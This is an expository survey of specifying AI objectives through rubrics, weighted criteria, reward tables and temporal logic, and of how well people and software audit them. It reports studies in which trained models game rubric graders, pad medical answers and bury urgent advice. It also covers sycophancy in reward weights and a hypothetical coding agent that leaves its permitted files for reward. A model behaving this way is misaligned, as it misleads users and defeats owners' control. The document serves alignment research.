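Mu and colleagues use one score that weights safety and usefulness equally. Their method scores 97.1, and human labels score 91.7. Someone who considers an unsafe response much worse than a needless refusal might still choose the human labels. The method also needs a capable grader. The largest of four graders judged 94% of the propositions correctly, the next largest 75% and the smallest 44%.

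### Learned concepts and longer lists

A concept-bottleneck reward model learns both the scores and the weights. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk et al., 2025) uses ten named concepts, including correctness, honesty, safety and verbosity. One part of the network scores a response on each concept, another reads the prompt and outputs ten weights, and the reward is the weighted sum. Honesty can therefore count for more in a medical question than in a request for a limerick. But the weights depend only on the prompt, so they still can't make the value of a question depend on whether the agent left its files. An owner also can't read a single list of weights, because each prompt has its own.

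To tie each score to its named concept, the researchers trained the network on labels stating which of two responses was better on that concept. Because such labels are expensive, a program selected the ones estimated to be most informative. The network learned the concepts faster this way than from randomly chosen labels and predicted overall preferences about as well. A language model supplied all the concept labels, so the test didn't measure how well the scores match human judgments.

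Shan and Shao trace training on written criteria back to Anthropic's 2022 Constitutional AI, which applied the same principles to every prompt. Later systems generate a separate rubric for each prompt, and some revise the criteria as the policy model improves.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) give an example in *QUBRIC* where this works well. They rewrote vague prompts as specific scenarios and preferred criteria that contain the knowledge needed for grading. For example, a grader can check whether a response "explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" by looking for that claim, but must know the science to judge whether it "gives a scientifically accurate explanation". Critical criteria had a weight of 3 and optional ones 1. Training raised the model's score on difficult prompts in a standard chat benchmark from 71.0 to 76.5, and its average on three tests of legal,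 moral and narrative reasoning from 56.4 to 62.7. Training on criteria for the original prompts lowered the chat score to 68.6.

### A constitution as 329 criteria

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues turned all of Anthropic's constitution for Claude into criteria. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted them, each with a quotation from the constitution, a definition, a scoring scale and notes for the grader. After several rounds of trial grading and revision, there were 329 criteria, about 60% of them on avoiding harm and being helpful.

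Each criterion had to cover a single behaviour, with higher scores always meaning more of it. Overly harsh feedback and overly soft feedback therefore became separate criteria. Arguing the liberal side of a political question and arguing the conservative side were also separated, because a single left-to-right scale can't distinguish a response that argues both sides from one that argues neither.

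Some behaviours can't be identified from a single response. Praise, for example, may be sycophantic or deserved. To test for sycophancy or discrimination, the grader has the same model answer the prompt again with the user's opinion or the person's demographic details removed, then scores how much the substance of the answer changed.

Many of the criteria seldom came up in the experiments. The researchers kept 89: those whose scores varied at least as much as a yes-or-no criterion that 10% of responses meet, and any others they needed for steering.

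They did everything separately for three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model read the full constitution and picked the best of several responses to a prompt, then the best of those that remained, until it had ranked them all. The weights come from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula from pairs to such sequences of choices:

$$P(y \text{ is picked from } Y)=\frac{e^{\beta\cdot\phi(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'\in Y}e^{\beta\cdot\phi(x,y')}}$$

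Here $\phi(x,y)$ is the list of 89 scores, $\beta$ is the list of weights, and $\beta\cdot\phi$ is the weighted sum of the scores. The same model ranked the responses, graded them, and was later trained on the result, so a blind spot in that model could affect every stage.

### What changing the weights did

To steer a model, the researchers changed a few weights and used a program to select the highest-scoring candidate response to each training prompt. They then fine-tuned the model to imitate the selected responses.

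To shift political lean, the researchers raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, or the reverse. All three models moved in the intended direction, even on subjects absent from the training prompts, such as guns and abortion. Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of the range found among existing models. With an infinite weight, the most extreme setting, the program first keeps the candidates that do best on the targeted criterion, then uses the rest of the reward to choose among them. This makes the criterion a priority level, like the one that put scope first in the coding agent's ASP program.

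The helpfulness setting raised the weights on four criteria and left every criterion about harm unchanged. On requests where a more helpful answer tends to be less safe, all three models became more helpful and more harmful. An owner can use the written weights to choose a balance between helpfulness and safety, but the two still conflict. The settings for politics and helpfulness worked largely independently. The clearest exception was Gemma, which lost some of its strong conservative lean when the weight on helpfulness rose.

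The unintended reward for sycophancy appeared only in Gemma's fitted weights. Qwen's weight was close to zero and GPT-OSS's was negative. To correct it, the researchers penalised changing a judgment to please the user and changing it in the opposite direction to appear independent. They then asked each model to rate the same text out of five, once after the user praised it and once after the user criticised it. The penalties substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The training prompts contained only poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also narrowed for essays that argue a case. Some of the gap remained, partly because an imprecise grader sometimes gives the more sycophantic response the better score.

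In another experiment, models had to recommend a person one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers deliberately corrupted the preferences by reversing a growing share of those that went against gender stereotypes, up to all of them. Neural reward models learned the bias, and the models trained on their choices reproduced it, even when recommending films. With the criteria as the reward, the share of stereotyped recommendations changed little.

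The criteria were resistant to the bias because they could barely represent it. One of them measures whether a person's gender changes the answer, but none records which gender benefits. The same limitation would prevent the reward from capturing a legitimate preference that the criteria don't cover. The comparison also somewhat favoured the criteria, because the neural models were trained on 400 preference pairs from the corrupted task, while the criteria's weights were fitted to 200 such pairs and uncorrupted rankings from the other three tasks.

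All these results come from choosing among existing responses. Gaebler and colleagues did not test on-policy training, in which the model writes new responses, gets a reward for them and adjusts before writing more. They say this leaves open whether stronger optimisation would lead models to exploit the criteria.

### Satisfying the grader without meeting the criteria

Other researchers have tested on-policy training, mostly with a method called GRPO. For each prompt, the policy model writes a group of responses, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Over hundreds of steps, the model can come to produce responses that nobody would have put in a fixed pool.

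In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical and science prompts, using a weak grader in some runs and a stronger one in others. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria the grader had just begun to credit and measured how much of that credit a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. With the weak grader, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

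The most common mistake, a third of all cases, was giving credit for a criterion with two requirements when the response met only one. This matters when an owner writes conditions into a criterion. For example, "Asks a person before leaving its files and waits for the answer" has two requirements, and an agent may get full credit for asking and then going ahead without waiting. It is safer to grade each fact separately and let a program combine the results. The other mistakes were crediting claims that the response only implied and accepting a related topic in place of the exact point.

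*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds known biases into a grader to study such exploitation under controlled conditions. Researchers can then see when the model starts to exploit these biases during training and whether a detector detects it.

### Satisfying the criteria without giving a good answer

A better grader does not solve the problem if the list of criteria is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the medical model trained using the stronger grader. Judges who had the criteria preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but the same kinds of judges preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not have the criteria. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

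These rubrics put about 90% of their weight on things a response should contain, and less than 9% on correctness or things to avoid. It is much easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble. The researchers note that their evidence is a correlation, since they did not train a model on a more balanced list.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to summing the criteria scores. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts for 300 steps with separately graded criteria, then measured coverage and appropriateness on the same test prompts. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each prompt, like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria held out of training, such as whether the response states clearly that the user needs emergency care. Coverage rose from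 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

Responses became four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in text.

The researchers detected the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary risky test did not lower it, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a paraphrase could change it. The coding agent's owner would create the same incentive with thirty equally weighted criteria, only one of them about scope. The agent would lose a thirtieth of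 the reward for leaving the files, and might regain it by writing a longer summary.

### Making criteria count only together

The proposed fix, Protocol-level Rubrics, sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A response receives a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. It receives nothing for the group if a failure clause applies, for example because it delays urgent care.

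Grouping criteria this way means the model gains little from meeting one criterion, even an easy one, unless it usually meets the others in the group. Suppose that a group has three criteria with a weight of 1 each, and that the model meets them independently. If it meets each of the other two 10% of the time, perfecting the third adds only 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.03 points for every point it would have added in a plain sum. If it meets each of the others 90% of the time, the gain is 2.43 points.

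| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| same sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level Rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Protocol-level Rubrics, merged into one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

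Neither shorter answers nor different weights helped much. A penalty for moving away from the original model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so adding them up was part of the cause. However, the version with a single group had nothing to add up, and its appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's. As Mahmoud and colleagues suggest, missing criteria may well explain much of the remaining loss.

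Both of the simpler repairs have drawbacks. With all-or-nothing groups, a response that fails one requirement gains nothing by meeting the others, just as the agent that failed to finish could skip its record once the owner joined those two goals. With a single group, all the responses in a batch received the same reward about two thirds of the time, and the model learned nothing from those batches. One overall score avoids this and did almost as well as the full method, but the grader then weighs the criteria itself, as Auto-Rubric's judge does, so the owner can no longer read or set the weights.

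The damage also depends on the subject. Under the plain sum, appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. The science result is especially uncertain because, of two judges who compared the answers without any criteria, one preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%.

Fine-tuning the model on a published set of good medical responses, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3. Gaebler and colleagues trained their models in a similar way, so their encouraging results may not carry over to on-policy training.

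### Changing the list or stopping early

Another defence is to make the reward less predictable. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at every training step, using the same selection for all responses to a prompt so that their scores remain comparable. The paper reports scores from both the training grader and a stronger judge. Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter model's score on medical prompts from the stronger judge peaked at 31% after about 240 steps and then fell, while its score from the training grader kept rising to 72%.

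Dropout reduced the later decline without preventing it. On science prompts, the stronger judge's score fell 16 points from its peak when dropout removed about half the criteria at each step, and 22 points without dropout. The peaks were similar, at 69.8 and 67.5, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would gain little from dropout. *MetaRubric* (2026) instead revises and reweights the criteria during training in response to the policy model's mistakes. An owner who uses such a method has to keep every version of the list, because the original no longer matches the criteria used to reward the model.

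Deciding when to stop training normally requires an expensive judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal in the policy model itself. They had the model write responses with the criteria in its instructions, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those responses fell when the criteria were removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. But the signal can't detect missing criteria. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the gap kept shrinking until training ended, although judges without the criteria preferred the untrained model.

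## How well people and software can check a written objective

A missing criterion can spoil a model's answers even if the grader applies every other criterion correctly, so someone has to audit a written objective before training starts. The reviewer has to understand each rule, predict how the rules will work together, and notice what they leave out. In the coding agent's points table, almost anyone can read that finishing earns two points. It takes some arithmetic to predict that the agent will leave its files if finishing earns seven, and experience with coding agents to notice that no attribute covers deleted databases.

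### Judging whether a specification guarantees the right result

The most thorough tests of prediction come from robotics. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) used signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and numerical comparisons to LTL. For example, $\mathbf{G}_{[0,10]}(d>1)$ means that the distance $d$ stays above 1 from time 0 to time 10.

The researchers showed 62 adults small grids, each with a game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's movements. Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the stationary red agents. For each specification, participants chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfies it wins, some plans that satisfy it lose, or no plan can satisfy it. They first practised with feedback, then judged 30 cases each and earned extra money for correct answers.

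On average, participants judged 45% of the specifications correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have scored 33%, and approving every specification without reading it would have scored about 50%, because half of them were valid.

Most errors came from people approving faulty specifications. Participants were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but the reverse was true for specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The coding agent's owner would make the same mistake by checking only that the best outcome is the intended one.

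Unfamiliar symbols don't explain the low scores. Participants saw specifications as raw formulas, indented English or decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no measurable difference to their accuracy. Length made no measurable difference either, although all the specifications were short compared with those for real robots.

The 13 participants who knew formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) did somewhat better, but their scores varied widely. They were also very confident, and just as confident when wrong as when right. The other 49 were slightly less confident when wrong, but the difference was too small to be useful. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to which approvals need rechecking.

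Siu and colleagues also searched one database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that connected temporal logic with interpretability, explainability or transparency. They found 25 that claimed people could understand the specifications. None had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors, and only three cited any social science in support.

In a follow-up study, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) gave 55 participants a similar game with only two possible answers, valid and invalid. Two groups had to draw example paths before answering. They needed three winning paths that obeyed the specification to call it valid, or one losing path that obeyed it to call it invalid. For one of these groups, software checked whether each path obeyed the specification. A control group answered without having to draw paths.

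| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and random guessing would have given 50%. People who wrongly approved a faulty specification had usually drawn paths that obeyed it, so they understood the constraints well enough to follow them. But three winning paths don't rule out a losing one that also obeys the specification. One participant used a better strategy, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught.

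This study did not replicate the approval bias, since people did about equally well on valid and faulty specifications, but their accuracy was again low. The study lasted only one session, whereas the teaching method behind the drawing exercise has mostly shown its benefits over a semester or more.

### Better results on narrower questions

People answer more accurately when the question is smaller. Siu and colleagues summarise a 2014 study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, who tested students on Z, a notation that describes software with sets and logic. The students correctly answered 89% of the questions about symbols, 79% of those about logical implications and 63% of those about incomplete operations. All were taking a course on formal specification, so a typical owner would probably do worse.

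In earlier experiments, Vinter and colleagues found that even trained computer scientists often interpret Z as if it were everyday language. For example, they treat a case as relevant because it mentions the same things as the rule, even if the rule doesn't apply to it. They were more likely to make such mistakes when a specification described familiar, real-world things. The coding agent's attributes all have familiar names, so a reader may assume that "asks a person first" includes waiting for the answer.

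A mistake in a research talk led Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) to study LTL in *Little Tricky Logic*. The speaker had introduced the logic incorrectly, and neither the speaker nor an audience that knew some LTL noticed. The team tested students and 29 researchers on three skills: explaining a formula in English, writing a formula for an English sentence, and deciding whether a given sequence of events satisfies a formula.

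People made the most errors when writing formulas. They often left out "eventually" or "always", or added one where it didn't belong. In one question, they had to decide whether the formula *Red* is true of a panel whose red light comes on at the second step. It is false, because a formula without a temporal operator applies only to the first step. An owner who writes *records* instead of $\mathbf{F}\,\textit{records}$ would therefore require the agent to record its changes before it has made any.

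People did better at explaining formulas and at judging whether a single sequence satisfied one. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers about sequences, correct answers clearly outnumbered wrong ones in every comparison except one, a group of questions in which the sequence violated the formula. Violations therefore seem to be harder to recognise here too.

### Reading and writing small reward tables

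None of these experiments asked people to audit a CP-net, a set of GAI tables, a rule list or an additive scoring sheet. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) comes closest. Its reward tables have a row for each fact and a column for each action. When the agent acts, it gets the sum of that action's entries for every fact that is true at the time. For instance, one entry gives a robot 50 points if it ends the task while holding a suitcase.

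Fifteen people, most with no training in AI, saw such tables for three simple robot tasks. For each table, they tried to pick which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce, and 91% of their answers were correct. They did about as well (93%) with a plain list of the facts the robot should make true.

Writing the tables was much harder. Another 15 people watched a video and tried to specify the behaviour in it. Only 47% of their reward tables produced that behaviour, and only 18% of their lists of goals were correct. Many lists included facts that were no longer true by the end of the video, such as that the robot was holding the suitcase. In a later version the video highlighted facts as they became false, and five new participants got 73% of the lists and 67% of the tables right.

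The 91% is encouraging for owners who want to predict how a small table ranks a few given outcomes. But the tables had only six or seven facts and four or five actions, and nothing happened by chance. The participants also saw all the candidate behaviours, so they didn't have to think of a bad one that the table would allow. People did badly at that task in capture the flag.

Experts make mistakes with even smaller tables. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 specialists in reinforcement learning to write rewards for a simulated creature that should be hungry as little as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The reward has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. 53% of the specialists wrote numbers for which the best strategy differed from the intended one.

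A common cause of these mistakes was that people scored each situation on its own, while a learning algorithm adds up rewards over time. Suppose the coding agent gets 1 point for every step inside its files and 5 for finishing, which ends the attempt. Both numbers look sensible, but an agent that finishes at the third step earns 8 points, while one that does nothing for twenty steps earns 20.

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposes four tests of how well people understand a reward function. People describe the robot's objective in their own words, pick the relevant features from a list that also contains irrelevant ones, choose the best of several behaviours, and demonstrate the best behaviour themselves. The last two tests are included because someone may know every weight and still be unable to work out what the robot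 will do. The paper describes a planned experiment but reports no results.

An owner who borrows the last test should be careful with its scoring, because a person can score high while being wrong about the most important choice. The score is the reward of the person's demonstration divided by the best possible reward. Suppose finishing is worth 7 points and the coding agent can't finish without leaving its files. The best outcome is then to ask, leave the files and finish, which is worth 11. An owner who expects the agent to stop demonstrates an outcome worth 10 and scores 10/11, or 91%.

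### How far the results apply to preference languages

A row of a CP-net is simpler than most of the capture-the-flag specifications because it ranks the values of one attribute and doesn't require the reader to imagine an agent moving around a grid. Owners also know their own agents and wishes, whereas the participants had learned the game minutes earlier. Owners will probably read single rows and table entries with better than the participants' 45% accuracy.

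The result is more relevant to questions about the whole text. To answer "Does this specification ever reward leaving the files?", a reviewer must rule out every bad case, as with "Can a plan that obeys this specification lose?" The written rows also imply much more than they state. In the coding agent's CP-net, five rows determine the order of 74 pairs of outcomes, most of them only through chains. It seems likely that people would miss bad cases here too, but only an experiment with preference languages could show whether they do.

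Such an experiment should report the share of planted faults that reviewers find, not just their accuracy. If one rule in forty is faulty, a reviewer who approves everything is right about 97.5% of the rules. The experiment could also test two changes suggested by Siu and colleagues, which are to ask people which of several specifications is right, instead of whether one is, and to show examples of behaviour beside the rules. Hurley and colleagues wonder whether lawyers, compliance officers or forensic accountants would do better, since their work partly involves finding cases that meet the rules but defeat the rules' purpose.

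### What software can check

A program can go through every case, or prove something about all of them at once, and it won't stop at the first good example. Several checks are useful for preference languages:

- **Cycles.** The program lists all the improving flips and repeatedly removes an outcome that has nothing left above it. If it gets stuck before removing them all, the rules contain a cycle. With the coding agent's five rows, it removes all 16 outcomes. With the earlier rules that made questions and records depend on each other, it can't remove even one.
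- **Conflicting rules.** A solver looks for a case in which two rules apply and give different answers, as Lyu and Rahmani did for their labeler. For the owner's two loose rules about asking outside the files, it would return the case in which the agent has left and finished.
- **Rules that never apply.** Lyu and Rahmani also had the solver confirm that each rule can apply to at least one case. A penalty for staying inside the files while editing a file outside them would fail this test. A reader might count it as protection although it has no effect.
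- **Uncovered cases.** The program lists the combinations of attribute values for which no rule gives an answer.
- **Bad outcomes that rank too high.** The program searches for an outcome that the owner would reject but the specification ranks above an acceptable one.

The last check is closest to what people failed to do in capture the flag. Unlike the other checks, it requires a statement of what counts as bad.

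Learning algorithms can exploit even a simple reward, so quick tests like this are worth running on small reward tables too. In the hunger task, Booth and colleagues discard any reward function that gives at least as much reward for being hungry but not thirsty as for either situation in which the creature has eaten. Under such a function, the creature would do best to stay by the water and drink.

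### Checking the coding agent when finishing is worth 7

Suppose a colleague thinks the coding agent gives up too easily and proposes raising the points for finishing from 2 to 7. A program first checks the new totals against the five CP-net rows. It finds no violation, because finishing was already better than not finishing and no row ranks finishing against scope.

The program then compares the old ranking with the new one. Of the 120 pairs of outcomes, 12 change. Nine pairs reverse, two ties become preferences and one preference becomes a tie. The table groups the 12 pairs by where the agent worked and gives an example from each group, with a record kept in every case.

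| Where the agent worked | Pairs that change | Example | Old scores | New scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inside its files in both outcomes | 3 | finishing after a needless question, against stopping without one | 10 and 10 | 15 and 10 |
| outside them in both | 4 | finishing without asking, against asking without finishing | 2 and 4 | 7 and 4 |
| outside them in one, inside in the other | 5 | asking, leaving and finishing, against stopping inside | 6 and 10 | 11 and 10 |

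The colleague probably wanted the first change. The second may be a surprise, because an agent that has already left its files now scores better for finishing than for having asked.

The program can check the owner's main wish only if it is written down. On the strictest reading, an agent that stays inside the files must outscore one that leaves them, whatever else happens. The edit fails this test because the lowest score for staying is 7 and the highest for leaving is 11. Of the 64 relevant pairs, four are now in the wrong order and one is tied. In the tied pair, both agents score 7. One leaves without asking, finishes the task and keeps a record, while the other stays, asks a needless question, doesn't finish and keeps no record.

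On the weakest reading, staying without finishing must score higher than leaving and finishing only when the agent's questions and records are the same in both outcomes. Three of the four relevant pairs meet this requirement. The fourth does not, because an agent that asks and keeps a record scores 8 for staying without finishing and 11 for leaving and finishing.

The program can't determine whether that is a mistake. An owner who thinks asking justifies leaving the files might accept the edit and record it as an exception, while another might reject it or move scope to a higher priority level. The program can also show that the edit changes nothing for an agent with nobody to ask. If the task is impossible inside the files, that agent will still stop, because stopping scores 10 and leaving scores only 7.

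The program would have approved the edit based on the five rows alone. It found the problem because somebody had also written down what scope should outweigh.

### Showing people cases instead of formulas

People judge single cases better than whole specifications, so software can choose cases for them to judge. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, an editor that generates example behaviours for a formula so that its writer can see where it differs from what they intended. The researchers used it to formalise traffic scenarios and found it useful even though they had a background in logic, but they did not test it in an experiment.

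Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, go further, so that the owner never has to judge a formula. Their program keeps a large set of candidate formulas that fit the answers so far. It picks two, finds a sequence of events on which they disagree, and asks the person whether that behaviour is acceptable. Suppose the two candidates for the coding agent are

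$$\neg\textit{leaves}\;\mathbf{W}\;\textit{asks}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf{F}\,\textit{leaves}\rightarrow\mathbf{F}\,\textit{asks}$$

The left-hand formula forbids leaving before asking. The right-hand formula requires only that an agent that leaves also asks at some point. The sequence "leaves, asks" therefore satisfies only the right-hand formula, and an owner who rejects the sequence rules that formula out. If no sequence separates two candidates, they are equivalent and the program drops one without consulting the owner.

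The researchers tested the program on 36 target formulas. When it compared all the candidates, sometimes more than five million, it always found the target. On average it needed fewer than seven questions beyond an initial ten examples. It can also ask for a hint in ordinary language, such as "the object should be delivered after a pickup", and correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%.

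All the answers came from a simulated teacher that labelled every example correctly. A real owner will sometimes mislabel an example, and one wrong label can eliminate the right formula. The method should still suit people better than checking a formula, because they only have to say whether they would accept what happened.

Hurley and colleagues suggest showing behaviours that only just satisfy a specification, since these are the most likely to reveal a gap between the rule and its purpose. For the coding agent, the comparison between 11 and 10 is such a case.

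Neither method can show a case that its vocabulary can't describe. If the events are *asks*, *leaves* and *records*, no example will contain a deleted database. Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020) point out in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* that a specification never covers everything a physical system does, so any guarantee applies only to what somebody wrote down. For instance, under a rule against collisions, the safest choice for a self-driving car is to wait at the motorway entrance until no other vehicle is near. This is impractical on a busy road, but only somebody who knows what merging is for will see that a second rule is needed.

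### What tools can recover from a reward network

Learned reward models have no rules to read, but researchers can search their scores for faults. Christian and colleagues had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to their question about the greatest thing ever, which is about 128,000 answers for a model built on Llama and 256,000 for one built on Gemma. Like the list of all 16 outcomes for the coding agent, this search is exhaustive, so it can find faults that nobody suspected beforehand.

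Christian and colleagues found that the reward models they tested overvalued common words. The models also distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones, though a negatively worded question reversed this. They gave low scores to words for some groups of people. One small model scored "blacks" and "pathologist" about as badly as "killers". Christian and colleagues suggest that these low scores may be a side effect of training the models to be harmless.

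A complete search is infeasible for longer answers, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives about 16 billion two-token answers and an ordinary reply has hundreds of tokens. For longer sequences, the researchers used an optimisation method that searches for extreme scores but may miss some.

Other tools let researchers look inside the network. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for this and tests it on two open reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. In a standard reward model, the last step multiplies the network's final internal state $h$ by a fixed list of weights $w$ and adds a constant $b$, so the reward is $r = w\cdot h + b$. The state $h$ is a sum of contributions from the input and from two components in each layer. For a network with 32 layers, the reward is therefore an exact sum of 65 terms and a constant.

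This looks like a GAI network, but the terms correspond to components of the model instead of named attributes, and a term's size is a poor guide to how much its component affects the score. Nadaf compared the sizes with a direct test, which replaces one component's activity on the preferred response with its activity on the rejected one and measures how far the score moves. For one pair of responses on helpfulness, the last layers of Skywork contributed the largest terms, up to 5.6 points, but replacing their activity had almost no effect. Replacing the activity of a component in the first layer moved the score by 30 points.

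Across three such pairs, the correlation between the two rankings of components averaged −0.26 for Skywork and was close to zero for ArmoRM. Three pairs are a small sample, but they show that a large term is not necessarily important.

The library also searches for directions in the network's activity that correspond to concepts. Adding the direction for "confidence" raised Skywork's score, and so did adding the one for "hedging", although the two are near opposites. Perhaps both directions contain something else that the examples had in common. "Agreement" raised the score most, yet in a separate test Skywork gave much lower scores to sycophantic answers. These results may be compatible, since agreement isn't the same as sycophancy and the second test used only two pairs, but they don't clearly show an owner whether the model rewards flattery. By contrast, the criteria that exposed a reward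 for sycophancy in Gemma's judgments showed it as a single named weight.

These tools need access to the weights, which rules out the leading companies' private reward models. The replacement test takes about half an hour for one pair of responses on a model with eight billion parameters. More fundamentally, the tools can find a bias but can't show that none exists. By contrast, for a set of GAI tables, two searches can prove that scope comes first in every outcome the attributes describe. In a hybrid specification, the network that reads the attributes still needs its own checks.
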